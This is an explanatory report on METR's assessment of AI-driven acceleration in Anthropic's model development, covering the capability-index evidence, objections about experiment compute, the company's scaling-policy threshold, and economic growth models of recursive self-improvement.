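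The main public evidence is a capability index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many tests because any single test stops tracking progress once models get nearly everything right. The index estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so a model that does well on hard tests scores higher than one that does equally well on easy tests. Researchers can also compare models that took different tests.

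METR fitted one trend line to models from before October 2025 and another to later ones. The later line rose 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at the earlier rate.

The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Changing the assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

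A twofold speed-up in model progress is far smaller than the speed-up Anthropic's staff report in their own work. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two figures may be compatible, however, because a researcher may set up an experiment in an afternoon but then wait for computing power to run it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress might by now require researchers to work about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

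### A new trend or a single jump

The speed-up could also come partly from one unusually large model. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year, then rose by 29 in one year. A single large model could have added the extra 14 points once, or the yearly rise could have increased to 29 points. After two years, the total rise would be 44 points in the first case and 58 in the second.

Mythos is the obvious candidate for such a jump because it is larger than the Opus models before it. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support this explanation, but that the unreleased ones make it hard to defend. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

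An anonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a mixture of the two also fits METR's graph well. In this version, the index jumped substantially with Mythos, but still rose 1.63 times as fast afterwards as it had before. This is only an informal reading of a few data points, and dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models belonged to the Mythos family.

The measured speed-up also depends on the starting period. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rate look more impressive. The tests in the index are also nearly saturated, and all of them measure tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the speed-up extends to open-ended work.

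### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

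METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence that Anthropic withheld, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR adds that criticising redactions could affect its future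 access to companies.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

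The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI was mostly helping people with their research and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

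None of these figures isolates the effect of self-distillation or model merging. If either technique improved Anthropic's models, the index would rise just as it would from better data or a larger training run. The assessment's public evidence does not establish how much Anthropic uses these techniques, or whether people or agents improved the techniques.

### Tadepalli's objection about experiment compute

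METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is used to build the final models, as the cause of Anthropic's speed-up. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute, which is used to test ideas for those models, probably explains much of it.

If AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, Anthropic has a strong incentive to double the computing power for running them. Some of the resulting progress then comes from the additional chips. Tadepalli uses a formula that gives research labour slightly more weight than experiment compute. Splitting METR's 80% by those weights attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. On this estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to only about 1.4 times the old rate.

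The calculation assumes that Anthropic can keep adding computing power at the same cost per unit. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, explains that if extra compute was expensive, Anthropic would have added less of it, so AI would deserve more of the credit. For AI's share to return to 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Tadepalli thinks some increase is likely but doubts it would be this steep.

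Tadepalli has a good case that Anthropic should have expanded its experiment compute, but the case is based on incentives, not a measurement of what the company did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing power. These figures could help settle the dispute if they separated experiments from training.

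The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted extra experiment compute as an effect of AI, because the extra compute became worth having only once AI could supply enough experiments. Both figures could then be reasonable, since most of the speed-up might disappear without AI, and a limit on experiment compute could also remove much of it. Tadepalli therefore sees the argument as a reason for regulators to consider limiting experiment compute.

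### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic may also have benefited late from a change that OpenAI had already made. On the public version of the capability index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

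That speed-up came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's did not begin to improve faster until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled, but only once. If AI assistance had caused a separate speed-up, one might expect the industry's best models to have sped up twice, to around four times the original rate. Coding agents cannot explain OpenAI's doubling because they were not good enough in 2024.

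This explanation is hard to rule out using public data. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's faster progress lasted a year, but that doesn't refute the explanation, because OpenAI's faster progress also continued. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but most of its evidence for this is redacted. A further increase in Anthropic's rate of progress would be better evidence for AI assistance, since catching up should produce only one lasting increase.

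### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size and cause of the speed-up matter for Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026 as having two conditions:

- **Speed.** The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
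- **Cause.** The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The company's statements moved closer to the threshold during 2026. In this table, a system card is the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks:

| Date | Document | What Anthropic said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | "Well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI | Kwa |
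| August | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | Brinsa |
| August | Private version of the risk report | Central estimate just below 2 and probably too high, though exceeding 2 was plausible | Brinsa |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Early November | Filing for its planned sale of shares | It "may imminently meet" the threshold | Cotra |

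METR read both versions of the August report. According to Brinsa, it used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

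Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. This seems plausible but not certain. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If the earlier period included a slow stretch, the speed-up by the policy's standard would be smaller than 1.9. Tadepalli's argument also matters, because the policy does not count acceleration from faster growth in compute.

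## Whether faster research leads to ever faster progress

METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The pace could keep rising, stay at the higher level or fall back. Economists and forecasters study these possibilities with growth models developed for ordinary technology. The growth models are simple enough to work through by hand, and much of the disagreement about where AI research is heading is about the values of a few numbers in them.

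### A growth model for AI software

These models describe the growth of A, the level of AI software. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring A by the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

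Research raises A, but good ideas get harder to find. Developers can only once remove the duplicated text from their training data, for example. The standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general, is

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software:

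g = δ · R^λ / A^β

If a fixed number of people do the research, A rises while R stays the same, so growth slows. AI companies have avoided this by hiring. OpenAI's staff, for instance, has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

AI changes the calculation because better software also does more research. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A, and g is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call r the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research input doubles once.

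### One path on each side of the line

Suppose r is 1.25, λ is 1 and the first doubling of software takes a year. The next doubling needs 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much research. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the work takes 0.87 times as long. If r is 0.8, the next doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long.

| Doubling of software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
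|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 months | 12 months | 12.0 months |
| 2nd | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| 5th | 24.0 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| 10th | 57.1 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Total time for ten | 24.6 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

All three paths lead to software about 1,000 times as good, but at very different times. In the last column, the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. That can't happen, because training runs and experiments take time however good the software is. After two doublings, the slowing and accelerating paths are still less than four months apart.

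Fully automating AI research therefore does not guarantee that progress will keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

### How experiment compute raises the threshold

So far, the chips in this model only run AI researchers. Real research also needs computing power to test ideas. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the combined effect as

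speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

where both inputs start at 1. Here, labour means how fast everyone works, which is worth more than the same increase in headcount. Doubling both inputs doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46-fold. To double software progress by labour alone, a company needs 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour.

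Overall progress takes more, because part of it comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software and one third to training compute. Software progress then has to be 2.5 times as fast to double the total. The answer depends heavily on the exponents, and Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too:

| Labour exponent | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to double overall progress |
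|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 21 times |

The need for experiments also makes it harder for progress to compound. With r at 1.25 and experiment compute fixed, the next doubling of software still needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, but the extra AI labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast, so the doubling takes 1.19 times as long. This is the same slowdown as in the r = 0.8 column. With Greenblatt's exponents, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to compound. Similarly, in a published summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a compute exponent of about two thirds cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

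### If labour cannot replace compute

Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, since enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. That may be too optimistic. If researchers have already squeezed all they can out of each experiment, more thinking won't help until they can run more experiments. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace another:

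speed = [0.55 · labour^ρ + 0.45 · compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. The table keeps his weights and holds experiment compute fixed:

| How well labour replaces compute | Labour needed to double software progress | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2) | 3.1 times | 4.8 | No limit |
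| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | 3.5 times | 3.5 | No limit |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 11 times | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | Impossible | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When σ is below 1, AI labour alone cannot sustain acceleration, however high r is. In the third row, research can become at most 2.2 times as fast, and ideas keep getting harder to find after that.

The evidence on σ is inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that labour replaces compute fairly easily in its baseline model but poorly in a version based on frontier experiments. The frontier version seems more relevant to methods that work only at large scale, which automated researchers with a small experiment budget could easily miss. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) gives the transformer, the network design behind today's language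 models, as an example of such a method.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra runs this kind of calculation in reverse, starting from METR's assessment of Anthropic and working out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Each step needs an assumption:

1. **Overall progress is twice as fast because of AI.** This uses METR's central estimate and gives AI all the credit.
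2. **Software progress is two to three times as fast.** This assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate. If software accounts for between half and two thirds of progress, it has to speed up by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens the range because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
3. **Labour is four to nine times as productive.** Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5, so the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up. This assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before.
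4. **The uplift is now about ten.** After months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas, so the same pace takes more work.

As in Greenblatt's formula, the uplift refers to working speed, not headcount. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

The estimate roughly matches the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported informally, but such reports are unreliable. Small differences in the inputs to the calculation also produce large differences in the result. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies a labour uplift of only 2.1 before the last step, and its high figure of 3 implies 16. If Anthropic also doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, as Tadepalli's objection suggests it may have, the required labour uplift halves.

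Software's share of progress matters even more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the shared improvements account for about a fifth of the combined gain. If software's share were that low, doubling overall progress would take nearly 40 times the labour. However, this estimate leaves out developers' private methods, and the study found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability.

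Cotra's last step also implies that a constant labour uplift cannot maintain the faster pace for long without more compute, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If Anthropic's progress stays twice as fast without an extra increase in compute, the uplift must still be growing.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When software grows at a steady rate, the difficulty of improving it rises just fast enough to cancel out the growth in research effort. This means β · g = λ · (growth rate of R), so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple each year, r is 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use.

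Neither rate is well known. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026) found estimates of software progress ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies rarely disclose how much compute their models used, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to track progress for long. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Using tenfold instead of threefold growth would roughly double r if nothing else changed.

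Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, with returns between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares that range with other published estimates:

| What the researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
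|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's own estimate for language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges extend below 1. With Greenblatt's exponents and fixed experiment compute, only one central estimate would be high enough for progress to compound.

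Tadepalli's analysis splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Progress compounds only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

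Tadepalli estimates capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From how long research tasks take, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting estimate of returns is 3.45, well above 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

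Efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. At a value of 1.07, each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required twofold gain. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because the data are too poor, and the model leaves out experiment compute. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, which could make an acceleration more likely.

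In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Claude Code launched in February 2025. If the fourfold uplift reported in Anthropic's staff survey were accurate and the earlier uplift were close to zero, each point would have raised productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made researchers more than nine times as productive.

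The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note about the paper, two of them say the most uncertain link is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better methods. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

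### Better data and larger scale

Much software progress may come from better training data rather than from the steady flow of discoveries that these estimates assume. Ho points out that if progress were tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data has mattered far more than most of the field's recent algorithmic changes.

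*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a direct test in which researchers trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Better data may help large models less, because they have room to learn from lower-quality text. Better recipes also made much larger training runs possible, a benefit this comparison doesn't measure.

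Most of the datasets were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve them only so far. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that filtering pretraining data gives a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to expand, since AI can help build new tasks for reinforcement learning, but only where a reliable verifier can score the answers.

Larger training runs probably explain another part of measured software progress. In one study that Ho discusses, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale, but 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. Most of the gains in that study came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. If much of companies' software progress came from using such methods at larger scale, AI researchers on a fixed number of chips could not repeat it.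 Ho therefore considers a software-driven explosion less likely than before, but still possible.

### Where self-distillation and merging fit

In this model, self-distillation and merging mostly give software a one-time improvement. Suppose a technique halves the compute needed to train a model at a company whose software already improves threefold a year. That gain equals about seven and a half months of progress. Every later model can arrive that much earlier, but the time between models stays the same.

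Running experiments with less compute has a similar effect. Nvidia, for example, used averaged checkpoints to judge a training run before it finished. If such methods allowed twice as many experiments on the same chips, software progress would be about 37% faster under Greenblatt's formula. But this advantage would gradually shrink as new ideas became harder to find.

Distilling a large model into a small one also makes AI labour cheaper, which helps with efficiency, the weaker of Tadepalli's two conditions. However, a company that shrinks every new model by the same proportion gets more AI researchers per chip without making their number grow any faster.

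Ordinary distillation can also make software progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such comparisons usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho notes that distillation alone does not give a developer a more capable model than the largest ones it already has.

Gains from distillation or merging would compound only if each new model made the next round more productive, which it could do by being a better teacher or writing better training data. There is little evidence for this, because gains shrank over repeated rounds of both techniques. MASS is the main exception among self-improving systems. AI agents might also invent better versions of the techniques, but that gain would come from research labour and face the same limits as other research.

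### The case for rapid compounding

Cotra argues that researchers will probably speed up more and more as AI improves. If today's acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive within a year.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became convinced more recently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

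Patel mainly argues that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value new theories and questions as well as proofs, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method works. Models are already very good at trying many ideas and connecting results from different fields. One weakness of the comparison is that a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training method at full scale may take months and a large share of a company's chips.

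Anthropic co-founder Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that there is a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Even such full automation would not make progress compound if the returns to research are too low. A simpler forecast by Kwa, published in February 2026 and listed among METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. It predates most of the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration.

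Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a more general case that obstacles need not stop an acceleration. It concedes that data shortages would slow progress, for example because each new kind of AI system would arrive without a body of text about how to build and improve it. But it argues that the shortages would make every step harder by about the same amount. If every doubling in the r = 1.25 column took 50% longer, each would still take 0.87 times as long as the one before. The argument fails if the shortages get worse from one step to the next.

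### Friction and the supply of compute

Lambert expects that kind of worsening. In what he calls "lossy self-improvement", adding agents and compute brings more repetition and waste. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

Lambert's more specific objection is that agents are good at improving one metric at a time. A lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other skills. These observations fit the results from agent benchmarks, but Lambert made them in March 2026, and agents have improved a lot since.

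Cunningham and colleagues show how AI's uneven abilities could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

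More chips would ease many of these limits, but AI software cannot produce them quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that chip rental prices rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually. Higher prices make each additional experiment more expensive.

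Better AI can also bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and experiments. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone cannot. But its speed depends on how quickly companies can build factories, secure power and get building permits. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.
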